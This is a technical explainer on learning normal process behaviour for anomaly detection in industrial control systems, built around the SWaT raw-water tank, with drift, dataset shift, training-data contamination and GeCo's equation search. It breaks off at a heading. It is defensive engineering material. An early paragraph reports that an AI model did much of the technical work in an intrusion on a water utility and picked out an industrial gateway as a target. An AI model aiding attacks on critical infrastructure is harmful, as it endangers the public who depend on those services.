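# Learning normal process behaviour in industrial control systems: models that follow equipment drift and stay understandable to operators

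## How a plant is controlled, and what "normal" means when equipment ages

An industrial control system (ICS) is the combination of sensors, actuators, controllers and networks that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or chemical production. Sensors measure levels, flows, pressures and temperatures, and actuators, mostly valves and pumps, change them. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are rugged industrial computers that read the sensors in a continuous cycle and switch the actuators according to rules that an engineer wrote. Operators monitor the plant on screens, and a database called the historian stores the readings, often as one row per second.

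Those rows are the plant's process data. A program can learn the plant's normal behaviour from them and raise an alarm when new readings depart from it, whether the cause is a failed pump, a stuck gauge or an intruder. But the plant itself changes as pumps wear, pipes foul, gauges lose their calibration and managers run things differently. A model that fitted the plant at installation fits it slightly less well each year, and when the model is retrained, somebody has to check what it has learned.

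Intruders do try to reach the machinery of water utilities. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's municipal water utility. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the attacker was looking for data to steal until the AI model Claude, which did much of the technical work, identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. Guessing passwords for the gateway failed, and the attempt ended there. In another attack, tanks at a Texas water facility overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anyone noticed. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues cite this incident in *GeCos Replacing Experts* as a reason to monitor the process itself.

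### The raw-water tank

The running example is one tank in SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small but real treatment plant that the iTrust research centre runs at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe six stages that together produce 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of filtered water a minute. The first stage takes in raw water and holds it in tank T101. Five instruments and devices matter here:

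- FIT101, a flow meter on the inlet
- LIT101, a gauge that reports the water level in millimetres
- FIT201, a flow meter on the outlet
- MV101, a motorised valve that lets water in
- P101, a pump that sends water on to the next stages (P102 is its backup)

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, Adepu and Mathur (2018) explain that the first controller opens the valve MV101 when the level in tank T101 falls to a mark called Low and closes it when the level reaches High. The pump follows a different tank, T301, two stages downstream. It starts when T301 is low and stops when T301 is high, so the level in T101 rises and falls all day in a pattern that depends on both tanks. Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues add, in *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, that the open valve lets water in faster than the pump can take it out and that the valve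 takes time to open and close, so the level always goes slightly past both marks.

A list of permitted values is therefore a poor test of whether this tank is healthy. In an example from Adepu and Mathur, an attacker freezes the LIT101 reading at 790 mm, an ordinary level. The controller does not open the valve, the pump starts when T301 needs water, and the real level drops until the pump runs dry and grows noisy. Every reading on the screen is plausible by itself, but the attack can be detected because water is leaving the tank while the reported level stays the same.

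Normal behaviour is better described by relations between readings, which Adepu and Mathur call invariants. One is a rule: when MV101 is open, FIT101 must show flow. Another is the water balance. If *k* counts the readings and α converts flow into millimetres of level for a tank of this size, then

level(*k*+1) = level(*k*) + α × (inflow(*k*) − outflow(*k*))

### From prediction to alarm

Many detectors for process data work the same way, and the tank can serve as an example. The detector first learns a model from records of normal operation. For the tank, this model might be the balance above, with α estimated from the data. In service, the detector predicts the next readings from the current ones, then subtracts the prediction from the measurement to get the residual. A single residual is mostly noise, so the detector turns recent residuals into a score and raises an alarm when the score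 exceeds the alarm limit.

The way residuals are scored affects whether slow attacks are detected. Adepu and Mathur average the size of the residual over a number of readings. Wolsing and colleagues keep a running sum, adding each residual, subtracting an allowance for ordinary error, and never letting the sum drop below zero. In one SWaT attack, the LIT101 reading climbed by 1 mm every second. The error was small at any one moment, but the sum grew until it passed the limit. The same score stayed below the limit during attacks on other parts of the plant, so the operator could tell where to look.

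Learning only from normal operation avoids the need for examples of attacks and faults. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) describes a neural network that the same group trained on labelled attacks on SWaT. It caught more than 99.93% of the known attacks without a false alarm, but could not detect kinds of attack missing from its training data. Collecting examples of every kind is not feasible, because an attacker can combine targets, values and timings in almost unlimited ways. Few plants have any attack on record, and they cannot use another plant's examples because, as Wolsing and colleagues point out, two facilities are rarely built alike. Normal records, however, accumulate in the historian every day.

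Detectors that learn from normal records tend to raise false alarms. Raman and colleagues tried four standard methods that draw a boundary around normal SWaT data and flag whatever falls outside. False alarms made up between 35% and 64% of the alerts, depending on the method. (The false-positive rate, which is the share of normal moments that a detector flags, is usually much smaller.) In their tests, a predict-and-compare detector with one model per flow meter and level gauge did far better, catching about 99.9% of anomalies on those instruments with no false alarms. But it missed stealthy attacks because each model followed one instrument and did not account for how the instruments depend on one another.

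### Public test records

Researchers test these detectors on a handful of public datasets. The best known comes from SWaT, which Goh and colleagues ran continuously for 11 days from December 2015, attacking it only during the last four. The WADI dataset, which iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* documents, comes from a sister testbed for water distribution. HAI, from South Korea, connects a boiler, a turbine and a water rig through a simulator so that they behave like parts of a power station. icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset* (2020) lists four versions, released between 2020 and 2023.

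The other two are simulations. BATADAL began as a competition, for which Taormina, Galelli and colleagues simulated the water network of a medium-sized town and hid attacks in the data (*The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*, 2018). The Tennessee Eastman process simulates a chemical plant with five main units, and process engineers have used it as a benchmark for three decades. Its standard test cases are equipment and process faults. Versions differ slightly. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) uses 53 variables and 20 faults, while *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) uses 52 variables and 21 faults.

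| Record | Variables | Normal operation | Attacks or faults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | 51, every second | 7 days | 36 attacks | Goh and colleagues |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 15 attacks | iTrust |
| HAI (four versions) | 59 to 86, every second | 177 to 352 hours | 38 to 58 attacks | icsdataset |
| BATADAL | 43, every hour | 365 days | 14 attacks | Taormina and colleagues |
| Tennessee Eastman | 52 or 53 | varies by version | 20 or 21 faults | the two papers above |

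Anyone comparing published detection rates should first check the attack counts, which differ between sources. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 41 SWaT attacks, while the paper by Goh and colleagues lists 36. For WADI, iTrust lists 15 attacks and Wolsing and colleagues count 14. Simulated data also makes detectors look better. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues used measurements from real pilot plants instead of synthetic data and found average scores far below those that others report for the simulated Tennessee Eastman process.

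A worse limitation for studying ageing is that 11 or 16 days is too short for a pump to wear. iTrust partly makes up for this with SWaT by continuing to record the same plant. Its *Summary of available datasets* runs from December 2015 to March 2026.

### How normal behaviour changes

Even a new plant has more than one kind of normal behaviour. Taormina and colleagues give the example of a large volume of water leaving a tank at night, when demand is low. The same flow would be normal at breakfast time. Start-up, full load and cleaning also have their own normal readings, and each counts as a separate operating mode.

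Ageing and reorganisation add to that. The table lists the main kinds of change and how each would affect a model of the tank. The offset and gain figures are made up for illustration; those for the valve and tank T401 come from Raman and colleagues.

| Change | Example | Usual course | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor offset | LIT101 reads 20 mm too high at every level | Gradual, or sudden after a bad calibration | The balance still holds, but the valve opens and closes 20 mm too low |
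| Sensor gain error | FIT101 reads 5% below the true flow | Gradual | The predicted level rises too slowly whenever the valve is open |
| Valve wear | MV101 takes 12–15 seconds to move, up from 7–9 | Gradual | Flow starts and stops later than predicted |
| Pump wear | P101 moves less water per minute | Gradual | "Pump on" predicts too much outflow |
| Fouling | Filter membranes clog between cleanings | Recurring | Pressure readings repeat a cycle that the records must cover |
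| Seasonal load | Summer demand keeps the pump running longer | Recurring | The tank empties and refills more often |
| New setpoint | Operators run tank T401 between 250 and 1,000 mm, after 800 to 1,000 mm before | Sudden | Levels fall outside anything on record |
| Replaced part | A new pump has a different flow rate | Sudden | Relations that involve the pump jump overnight |

The water balance still holds after most of these changes because it uses measured flow, regardless of how slowly the valve opens or how worn the pump is. Relations that depend on how well a device performs, such as the delay between a valve command and the flow, change as the equipment ages. But a detector that checks only the balance will miss a constant offset in LIT101, which cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next, even though the pump is 20 mm closer to running dry.

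The SWaT testbed went into service in March 2015, so its valve MV101 was less than a year old when Goh and colleagues made their recording. A detector called AICrit learned from that recording how inflow follows the valve. Five years later the valve had slowed, and Raman and colleagues saw AICrit raise false alarms about it during a 2020 event on the testbed. AICrit also raised alarms about tank T401, which staff were by then running over a much wider range of levels. This is one valve and one tank on one testbed, and Raman and colleagues do not report how many false alarms there were. It is still good evidence, because the plant, instruments and detector were the same and only the equipment's age and operating practice had changed.

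Replacing equipment can be as disruptive as wear. Help Net Security reports that after an intruder wrecked an Israeli food producer's refrigeration compressors, the new units did not match the old ones and engineers had to rework the whole system. Records from before the repair therefore describe different equipment.

How easy a change is to detect depends on how it develops over time. *Random Bernoulli Features* tests two cases. In the first, a variable drops by 0.5 at sample 201 and stays there, and this step is easy to spot at its onset. In the second, a variable rises by 0.01 with every sample. This ramp is smaller than the noise at first and takes 50 samples to move as far as the step, but by sample 500 it is off by 3, six times the size of the step. Other changes recur and return to where they started. SWaT's filter membranes, for example, clog until the pressure drop across them passes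 0.4 bar, and then a cleaning cycle begins. A model can treat this as part of normal operation if its records cover whole cycles. For seasonal changes that takes a year of data, so seven days in December are not enough.

However, none of these shapes is enough to identify its cause. The paper uses the step and ramp to represent faults, but a recalibrated gauge also produces a step, and a slowing valve or an attacker adding 1 mm per second to LIT101 also produces a ramp. Drift here means a lasting change in the plant or its instruments that is not caused by a fault or attack that calls for an alarm. Whether a change calls for an alarm is a human judgement. For example, a valve that takes 14 seconds to close counts as drift if the maintenance engineer can accept the delay, but as a fault if the process needs it closed within 10 seconds.

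### Why neither a fixed nor a freely adapting model will do

One option is to leave the model unchanged as the equipment ages. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, warn that models built purely from data may not hold far beyond the conditions they were trained on, and an ageing plant slowly moves away from those conditions. With AICrit, the resulting alarms were technically right, because the valve had changed, but useless to the people receiving them.

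The opposite option is to let the model keep learning from all new data. Suppose T101 springs a leak and loses 0.05 mm of level per second, or 180 mm an hour. Neither flow meter measures the lost water, so the balance predicts a level slightly too high each second, the residuals add up, and a fixed model raises an alarm. If the model instead refits itself every night to the previous day's records, including a constant term that absorbs small errors in the balance, the constant settles near −0.05 within a day or so. The residuals shrink back to noise and the alarm stops, although the tank is still leaking. A patient attacker could try to produce the same result deliberately.

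Frequent updating also makes the model harder to check. The numbers an engineer approved at installation have since changed, possibly many times, and the engineer would have to work out which changes reflect a slower valve and which reflect a problem nobody has found yet. The difficulty depends heavily on the kind of model. In the tank's balance, a constant of −0.05 means that the tank loses water with the valve shut and the pump off, so an engineer who reads it will look for the leak. A neural network with thousands of weights could adjust to the same leak without any single weight looking wrong.

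## Recording normal operation to learn from

A detector learns only the behaviour in its training record, and the historian usually holds far more data than the detector needs. For tank T101, the record should include the two flow meters, the level gauge, the valve and both pumps. It should also include LIT301, the level gauge on tank T301, because that level triggers the pump, and without it the pump's starts and stops look random. The controller's commands are worth logging too, since a growing delay between a command and the flow shows that a valve is slowing down. Most public datasets lack commands, according to *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019).

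Some variables never change during a recording. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, dropped seven SWaT pumps for this reason and kept 44 variables. That is reasonable, since a model can't learn from a constant, but somebody should keep a list of what was dropped. If one of those pumps later starts, the detector will have no records of the plant in that state, and the operator should know that.

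The sampling interval determines which changes a model can detect. Kravchik and Shabtai kept one SWaT reading every five seconds and one WADI reading every ten, which reduced the data and made their neural networks less likely to memorise it. But at five-second intervals, the slowdown of the ageing valve MV101 spans only a row or two, and at one-minute intervals it disappears. BATADAL has only hourly readings, and Wolsing and colleagues found that prediction errors for one of its tanks were much noisier. A safe rule is to choose an interval short enough that the fastest change of interest spans several rows.

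### Start-up, recovery and bad rows

iTrust offers a version of SWaT's 2015 normal record without the first 30 minutes, when water was draining from the system. Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*, used that version. They also had to delete eight empty hours from the 2020 recording, along with a few rows that held error text instead of numbers.

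Recovery periods should also be cut from the recording. In one SWaT attack, the attackers froze the tank level reading LIT101 at 700 mm and kept the pump P101 running for 20 minutes. The tank then took a long time to return to its usual cycle, but the dataset labels the rows from that period as normal. After a real fault, the cut should therefore extend until the process has settled, which can be well after the repair.

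Deciding whether to keep start-ups in the record is harder, because start-up is also a normal operating mode. If the detector will run during start-up, the record must contain several start-ups, marked as such. If the engineer removes them, the detector should stay off until the plant is steady, because otherwise it will raise false alarms at every restart.

### Covering every operating mode

In Kravchik and Shabtai's strict version of the requirement, the training data must contain every state that occurs later and every transition between states. A simple check is to list the combinations of actuator settings, as Turrin and colleagues do. With *n* on/off devices there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, so the tank's valve and two pumps allow eight. A record in which pump P102 never runs can contain only four of them.

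Suppose a detector learned from such a record. With the valve shut, it predicts that the level falls by 0.4 mm a second when P101 runs and stays constant when P101 is off. Months later, P101 goes for repair and staff switch to the backup pump, P102. The level still falls, but the detector predicts no change, so the running sum grows by up to 0.4 mm a second. After a minute the unexplained drop is 24 mm, and the alarm returns each time P102 starts. This alarm looks the same as one for a leak, so staff who have learned to ignore it may ignore a real leak.

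The water balance would raise no alarm here, since it uses measured flow. Rules about individual devices are more likely to raise false alarms, even when people write them. Wolsing and colleagues collected 33 rules for SWaT from earlier publications. One requires P101 or P102 to run when T301 is below 790 mm. Another, for a similar situation, requires P101 specifically when T101 is above 810 mm and a downstream valve is open, so it would fail whenever the backup, P102, took over. The easiest remedy is to run P102 for several full cycles while the historian is recording.

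Operators are the best source for the list of modes, because some modes leave little trace. Raman and colleagues point out that in manual mode an operator can change a component's operating range because of demand, maintenance or a resource shortage. This is how tank T401 came to run far below its recorded levels. The recording needs to cover a full year to include the seasons and, if the plant makes several products, complete runs of each, including the changeovers.

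The modes are also very unequal in length. Machines spend most of their time in a few steady states, so a model can easily mistake a rare but legitimate state for a fault. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) grouped the normal records of three testbeds into statistical clusters and found that 22 clusters fitted WADI best, 24 fitted HAI and 25 fitted SWaT. An operator would not recognise each cluster as a separate mode, but with this many clusters, a single "typical" state would be a poor guide to normal operation.

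### How much data is enough

One way to find out is to fit the model on growing portions of the record and stop when it no longer changes. Wolsing and colleagues tried this with GeCo, their detector that learns one equation for each sensor and actuator. After each enlargement they compared the new equation for every variable with the old one. The change counts as 1 if the equation has a different form or uses different variables. Otherwise it is the relative difference between the two prediction errors:

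change = |MSE(new) − MSE(old)| / max(MSE(new), MSE(old))

MSE is the mean squared error, and the average over all variables gives a score between 0 and 1. On SWaT, the score levelled off after about 75% of the record (a little over five days), and detection stabilised at the same point.

They measured detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged moments that were real attacks) and recall (the share of attack moments that the detector flagged) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They also used eTaF1, a time-aware variant that keeps one long attack from outweighing several short ones. On BATADAL, training on 10% of the data, roughly five weeks of hourly readings, lowered F1 by only 0.002 and eTaF1 by 0.048, and cut training time by about 84%. They left out WADI because a single training run on it takes 46.9 days.

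The stopping score has two weaknesses. It treats two equations with the same variables and similar errors as nearly identical even if their coefficients differ, so an engineer who intends to read the model should compare the coefficients too. More seriously, the score levels off when the data contain nothing new. A month of records without P102 therefore gives a flat curve, even though the resulting model contains no information about P102.

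Other detectors need different amounts of training data. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, cut the training data for four of them. On SWaT and BATADAL, nearly all did about as well with half the data. On WADI, a detector that mines invariants needed almost the whole record and might have improved further with more. Performance often dropped suddenly as the data shrank, which suggests that much of the drop came from losing one particular event, which differed between detectors. These results are somewhat better than a plant could expect, because the group used the best settings it had found with the help of attack data, which a plant would not have.

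Neither study found that extra data did harm, but their longest real record covers two weeks. Five years of records from an ageing plant would mix data from when a valve was fast with data from after it had slowed. For such a plant, recent records that cover every operating mode are more useful than a long archive.

### Splitting the record and testing for a shift

Part of the record must be kept out of training to test the model on unseen data. The split should be chronological. The level in T101 hardly changes from one second to the next, so a random split gives almost every test row a near-copy in the training data, and even a model that has only memorised the data scores well. Ozbek and colleagues used a random split for ten of their detectors and list it as a limitation. For the eleventh, which takes sequences as input, they trained on the first 70% of the normal record, used the next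 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the final 15%, with no sequence crossing a boundary.

Splitting the record by time can leave a rare mode entirely in the training data or entirely in the held-out data. If P102 ran only in the last week, the engineer can move the boundary or record another period with P102 running, then refit the model on the whole record once the checks are done.

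The next check is whether each variable behaves alike in the earlier and later parts. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test. Let F₁(*x*) be the share of earlier readings at or below the value *x*, and F₂(*x*) the same share for later readings. The K-S statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F₁(*x*) − F₂(*x*)|

If LIT101 was below 600 mm for 30% of the earlier period and 55% of the later one, D is at least 0.25. The p-value reported with D is of little use here. With 250,000 rows in each half, even a D of 0.004 is statistically significant. The test also assumes that readings are independent, and readings taken one second apart are not.

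D can also be misleadingly large, rising to near 1 after a tiny offset in a gauge that normally stays within a very narrow band. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore scale each variable to between 0 and 1 and measure the area between the two curves instead. When only a training record exists, they compare its first half with its second. They then drop unstable variables, twelve of them in WADI.

Dropping a variable reduces false alarms but leaves a blind spot, so it should be a last resort. It is better to find out first why the variable moved, since the cause may be an operating mode missing from the recording, which more recording would capture. Published results also deserve some suspicion over how variables were selected. Kravchik and Shabtai recommend using both training and test records when both are available, but operators of a live plant must choose variables before future records exist.

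### What the SWaT and WADI records show

Turrin and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2020. They removed the attack rows from the test records and counted a sensor as stable if D was below 0.20 and the p-value met a further condition. They then repeated the test for each combination of actuator settings and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Stable sensors, training against test | Stable within the same actuator settings | Test-record combinations also in training |
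|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 53% |
| WADI | 69 of 84 | 18 of 84 | 83% |
| BATADAL (simulated) | 30 of 31 | 10 of 31 | 97% |

SWaT had changed within days, partly because the testbed stays unstable long after each attack. Some test rows labelled normal therefore record recovery. The middle column is probably too harsh because it counts brief and long-lasting combinations equally.

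None of the 25 sensors was stable when compared with the 2020 recording, and the two recordings shared almost no actuator combinations. Some of the difference comes from a change in coding, because after 2015 the testbed began using an additional code, 2, for actuator states. Identical behaviour could therefore look different in the data, so it helps to check codes and units before attributing a sudden shift to the equipment.

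The effect of the shift also depends on the detector. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, scored the residuals of five detectors in the same way and set each alarm limit to flag 1% of the normal training moments. With these limits, four detectors that use neural networks flagged 78% to 80% of the normal moments in SWaT's test record, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. GeCo predicts a tank's next level from its current level and the flows, which probably explains why it is barely affected when the tank spends more time at a different height.

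By contrast, WADI looks stable in the table, but for three of the five detectors the typical score in the later record was more than 20 million times its expected size. A variable that barely moved during training could cause this, because the score measures each deviation relative to the spread seen in training. Testing variables one by one is therefore a useful first check, but the engineer should also run the fitted model on the latest held-out stretch and look at its residuals.

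### Faults and attacks hidden in the record

A record of normal operation can include attack rows because of missing labels, misaligned time windows or careless merging of exports, and an intruder can alter the historian. To measure the effect of contamination, Ozbek and colleagues altered SWaT training data in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack rows labelled as normal, added the attack rows closest to the average normal reading, or added random noise to some of the normal rows. The amounts ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. The table gives each detector's score with clean data and its largest drop under any of these conditions.

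| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean data | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Angles to its 10 nearest training rows | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| LOF | Data density compared with its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM-AE | Neural network that reconstructs 30 rows at a time | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| AE | Neural network that reconstructs single rows | 0.867 | 0.302 |
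| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| MCD | Distance from an average that ignores outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| SVM | Boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Reconstruction from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Histogram of each variable | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation Forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

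Four of the five detectors with the best scores on clean training data did far worse at the lowest level of contamination. With 1% of random attack rows in the training data, about 46 minutes' worth, LOF fell from 0.876 to 0.398 and LSTM-AE from 0.881 to 0.440. ABOD, LOF and KNN compare a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few stored attack rows are enough to make a similar attack look normal. PCA and the histograms summarise the whole record, so a few rows barely change them. Random noise did little harm, though the group tested only one noise level.

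The random split probably exaggerates the losses of the neighbour-based detectors, because the added rows come from the same attacks as the test rows and are often only seconds apart from them. The experiment is therefore closest to a plant where an attack went unnoticed during recording and later happened again. However, the group set every alarm limit with clean, labelled attack data, which makes all the scores better than a plant could expect.

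GeCo performed fairly well in a milder test, in which Wolsing and colleagues left two attacks in its training data. F1 fell by an average of 4 percentage points across four datasets. False alarms also fell, by 10 on SWaT and 18 on HAI, but this is not necessarily an improvement. GeCo derives each alarm limit from the largest score in the training record, so an attack left in the record can raise the limit and make the detector less sensitive.

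Ozbek and colleagues recommend integrity controls for training data and choosing models with contamination in mind, but they do not prescribe a screening method. An engineer can use the maintenance and incident logs to decide what to cut, test the remaining record against physics that does not come from the data, and then keep a read-only copy of the approved record. For T101, the factor α in the water balance can be calculated from the tank's floor area. If the tank was already leaking when recording began, a balance with the calculated α and no fitted constant shows a steady loss while the valve is shut and the pumps are off. A constant estimated from the record would hide the leak, as would nightly refitting.

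Another check is to fit the model on one part of the record, score the rest, and then swap the parts. An operator should look at the highest-scoring stretches before anyone deletes them, because automatic outlier removal will discard rare but normal operation, such as the one afternoon when P102 was running, along with any hidden attack.

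## Fitting models an operator can read

A readable model has parts, such as equations, rules or states, that an engineer can check against the plant. The water balance for tank T101 is readable because each term stands for a level or a flow. Writing such relations by hand for a whole plant is hard. Wolsing and colleagues mention that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board worked for months to derive a model of SWaT, a plant with only about fifty sensors and actuators, and failed. Several newer methods generate the relations automatically for an engineer to check.

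### How GeCo finds its equations

GeCo's equations, one for each process value (a sensor reading or an actuator state), all have the same basic form:

next value = a × current value + B

The factor a describes what happens when nothing else acts on the value. For a tank level it is 1, because the level stays put when no water flows. For the temperature of a heated vessel it is slightly below 1, because the vessel cools. B is the effect of up to three process values, u₁ to u₃. GeCo takes the form of B from a short list of function templates:

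- Additive: B = b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + b₃u₃
- Multiplicative: B = b₀ + (b₁u₁) × (b₂u₂) × (b₃u₃)

For each process value, GeCo then searches for the best equation:

1. Pick a template and a set of up to three inputs.
2. Fit a and the b's to the first 80% of the training record by least squares, which means choosing the numbers that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible.
3. Calculate the mean squared error of this equation over the whole record.
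4. Repeat for every template and every set of inputs, and keep the equation with the smallest error.

GeCo needs no piping diagram, because the search tries every combination. But an engineer who knows the physics can add templates. Wolsing and colleagues added one for mixing two streams of water at different temperatures. For a tank in the HAI testbed, the search then picked the correct inputs: the flow and temperature of the incoming warm water, the tank's fill level and its own temperature. In the fitted equation, the tank's temperature moves towards that of the incoming water, and faster when the tank holds little water, as it should.

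### The tank equation

For the level gauge LIT101, with two inputs allowed, GeCo learned this equation:

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

FIT101 measures the inflow and FIT201 the outflow. Levels are in millimetres, flows in cubic metres per hour, and each time step is one second. From 48 process values, the search selected the same two flow meters an engineer would have chosen.

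The coefficients can also be checked against the tank's floor area. One cubic metre per hour is 0.000278 cubic metres per second, which raises the level in a tank with a floor area of A square metres by 0.278/A millimetres each second. A coefficient of 0.192 therefore implies a floor area of 1.45 m², and 0.197 implies 1.41 m². The two areas should be equal because they describe the same tank, and they differ by less than 3%. Noise or a small flow meter error could explain the difference. An engineer can also measure the tank to check the area.

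The constant 0.009 mostly offsets the difference between the two coefficients. When both flows average 1.8 m³ per hour, the outflow term exceeds the inflow term by 0.005 × 1.8 = 0.009 mm per second, which the constant cancels exactly. With the valve shut and the pump off, the constant implies that the tank gains 32 mm an hour even though nothing is flowing in, so an engineer should read the three numbers together rather than judge any one of them alone.

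Here is one step with made-up readings. The level is 600 mm, the inflow is 2.5 m³ per hour and the outflow is 2.0:

600 + 0.480 − 0.394 + 0.009 = 600.095 mm

If the gauge then shows 600.2 mm, the residual is about 0.1 mm, which is ordinary noise. In the SWaT attack that pushed the LIT101 reading up by 1 mm every second, the gauge would show 601.095 mm and the residual would be 1 mm. The residual would be 1 mm again the next second, because each prediction starts from the latest falsified reading.

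The published equation is probably simpler than the one GeCo used in its benchmark tests, where Wolsing and colleagues allowed three inputs. An extra input rarely makes a least-squares fit worse, and GeCo has no penalty for adding one, so the benchmark equation for LIT101 may well contain a third term with no physical meaning. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing such terms. Its fitted balances for SWaT's tanks included flows from unrelated stages of the plant, and removing those flows lowered R², the share of the variation that an equation explains, by at most 0.005. An engineer who wants to read the model should therefore accept the shorter equation unless the longer one is clearly better.

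### Results on four datasets

Wolsing and colleagues tested GeCo against five other automatic detectors. Seq2SeqNN is a neural network that predicts the next readings, and PASAD compares a signal's recent values with patterns from training. SIMPLE, TABOR and Invariant, explained later in this section, are readable to varying degrees. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks detected, followed by the number of false alarms.

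| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 86.1%, 4 | 78.6%, 0 | 90.0%, 8 | 100%, 0 |
| SIMPLE | 75.0%, 18 | 64.3%, 8 | 88.0%, 4 | 71.4%, 4 |
| TABOR | 55.6%, 27 | 57.1%, 3 | 46.0%, 4 | 14.3%, 2 |
| Invariant | 86.1%, 182 | 42.9%, 2 | 50.0%, 12 | 100%, 865 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 75.0%, 36 | 64.3%, 7 | 26.0%, 14 | 14.3%, 1 |
| PASAD | 44.4%, 14 | 35.7%, 3 | 16.0%, 51 | 78.6%, 32 |
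| 33 expert rules | 52.8%, 3 | – | – | – |

GeCo detected the most attacks on all four datasets, tying with Invariant on two, and raised few false alarms. It also worked on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, where it detected all five attacks without a false alarm after training on 5.5 hours of data with default settings.

In these figures, an attack counts as detected even if the alarm covers only part of it, and GeCo flagged just 32% of the attack moments on WADI. An alarm counts as false only if it is at least 60 seconds away from any attack. The results for competing methods come from re-implementations, which sometimes perform much worse than originally published. For example, Invariant's developers reported detecting every WADI attack, while the re-run detected 42.9%. The ranking on WADI therefore depends on which results are used.

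The comparison with expert rules is also inexact. Wolsing and colleagues started with 63 rules and dropped 14 duplicates and 16 rules that caused many false alarms. The remaining 33 detected about half of the attacks. They fairly represent what researchers have published, but nobody designed them as one complete set for the plant, and a dedicated team might do better. However, dropping the 16 rules made the set appear to raise fewer false alarms than it would have in operation.

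### What the search costs

With *t* templates, *n* process values and up to three inputs, the number of equations to fit is

t × n × (1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)/6)

For large *n*, the number of fits grows roughly with the fourth power of *n*, so doubling the number of process values means about 16 times as many fits. SWaT, with 48 values, needs 1.77 million fits, which took 15.1 hours on 128 processor threads. WADI, with 122 values, needs 73.9 million fits, which took 46.9 days, partly because its longer record makes each fit slower. Once trained, GeCo checks a new set of readings in under two milliseconds.

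A plant with several hundred sensors would have to restrict the search. Wolsing and colleagues suggest considering only components that are close together, but warn that this can miss unexpected relations. A restricted search can also miss obvious ones. FIT201, the flow meter on T101's outlet, is numbered as part of SWaT's second stage, so a search confined to the first stage would never find the tank equation. Groups of variables should therefore overlap at the boundaries.

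Choosing the inputs accounts for the 46.9 days. Updating only the coefficients of equations already chosen would take one fit per process value, or about 14 minutes of processor time for WADI at the speed that Wolsing and colleagues measured. So a plant can update GeCo's coefficients as often as needed, but can rarely repeat the search for new relations.

GeCo also has two alarm settings, which Wolsing and colleagues chose separately for each dataset. The scale factor multiplies the highest running sum in the normal record to give the alarm limit. The growth factor caps how far the sum can rise past the limit, which affects how soon an alarm ends. The scale factor was between 1.3 and 1.4 for SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, but 8.02 for HAI. Wolsing and colleagues scored 400 random combinations of settings against labelled attacks and found wide ranges of settings that scored about the same. They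 recommend starting at 1.5. However, without recorded attacks, operators cannot tell whether their plant resembles HAI more than SWaT.

### What a one-second equation misses

If LIT101 slowly loses its calibration and its reading rises by 1 mm a day, the drift adds about 0.00001 mm to each second's residual. Every second, GeCo subtracts an allowance from its running sum, equal to the mean plus one standard deviation of the size of normal residuals. If the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, the allowance is about 0.28 mm, more than 20,000 times the drift per second. The sum therefore never builds up, and the drift causes no alarms.

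The same tolerance helps an intruder who shifts the reading by 1 mm a day. After 100 days, the valve MV101 opens with 100 mm less water in the tank than the screen shows, which leaves the pump closer to running dry. The attack that GeCo caught shifted the reading by 1 mm a second, 86,400 times as fast.

GeCo's sum can also miss quicker changes. With noise of 0.2 mm, a leak of 0.05 mm per second stays within the allowance. A running sum with a smaller allowance could detect it, but applying the water balance over a longer interval as well is a better remedy. Over an hour, the leak removes 180 mm, which is far more than the gauge noise, because that noise does not grow with the interval. Errors in the flow terms do add up and, given the constant of 0.009, can reach about 30 mm in an hour, so the hourly limit has to be wider than that.

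The balance cannot detect a gauge that drifts 1 mm a day over any interval, because errors in the flow meters grow much faster. Detecting this drift requires an independent measurement, such as a dip reading during an inspection or a float switch at a known height.

### Rules mined from the record

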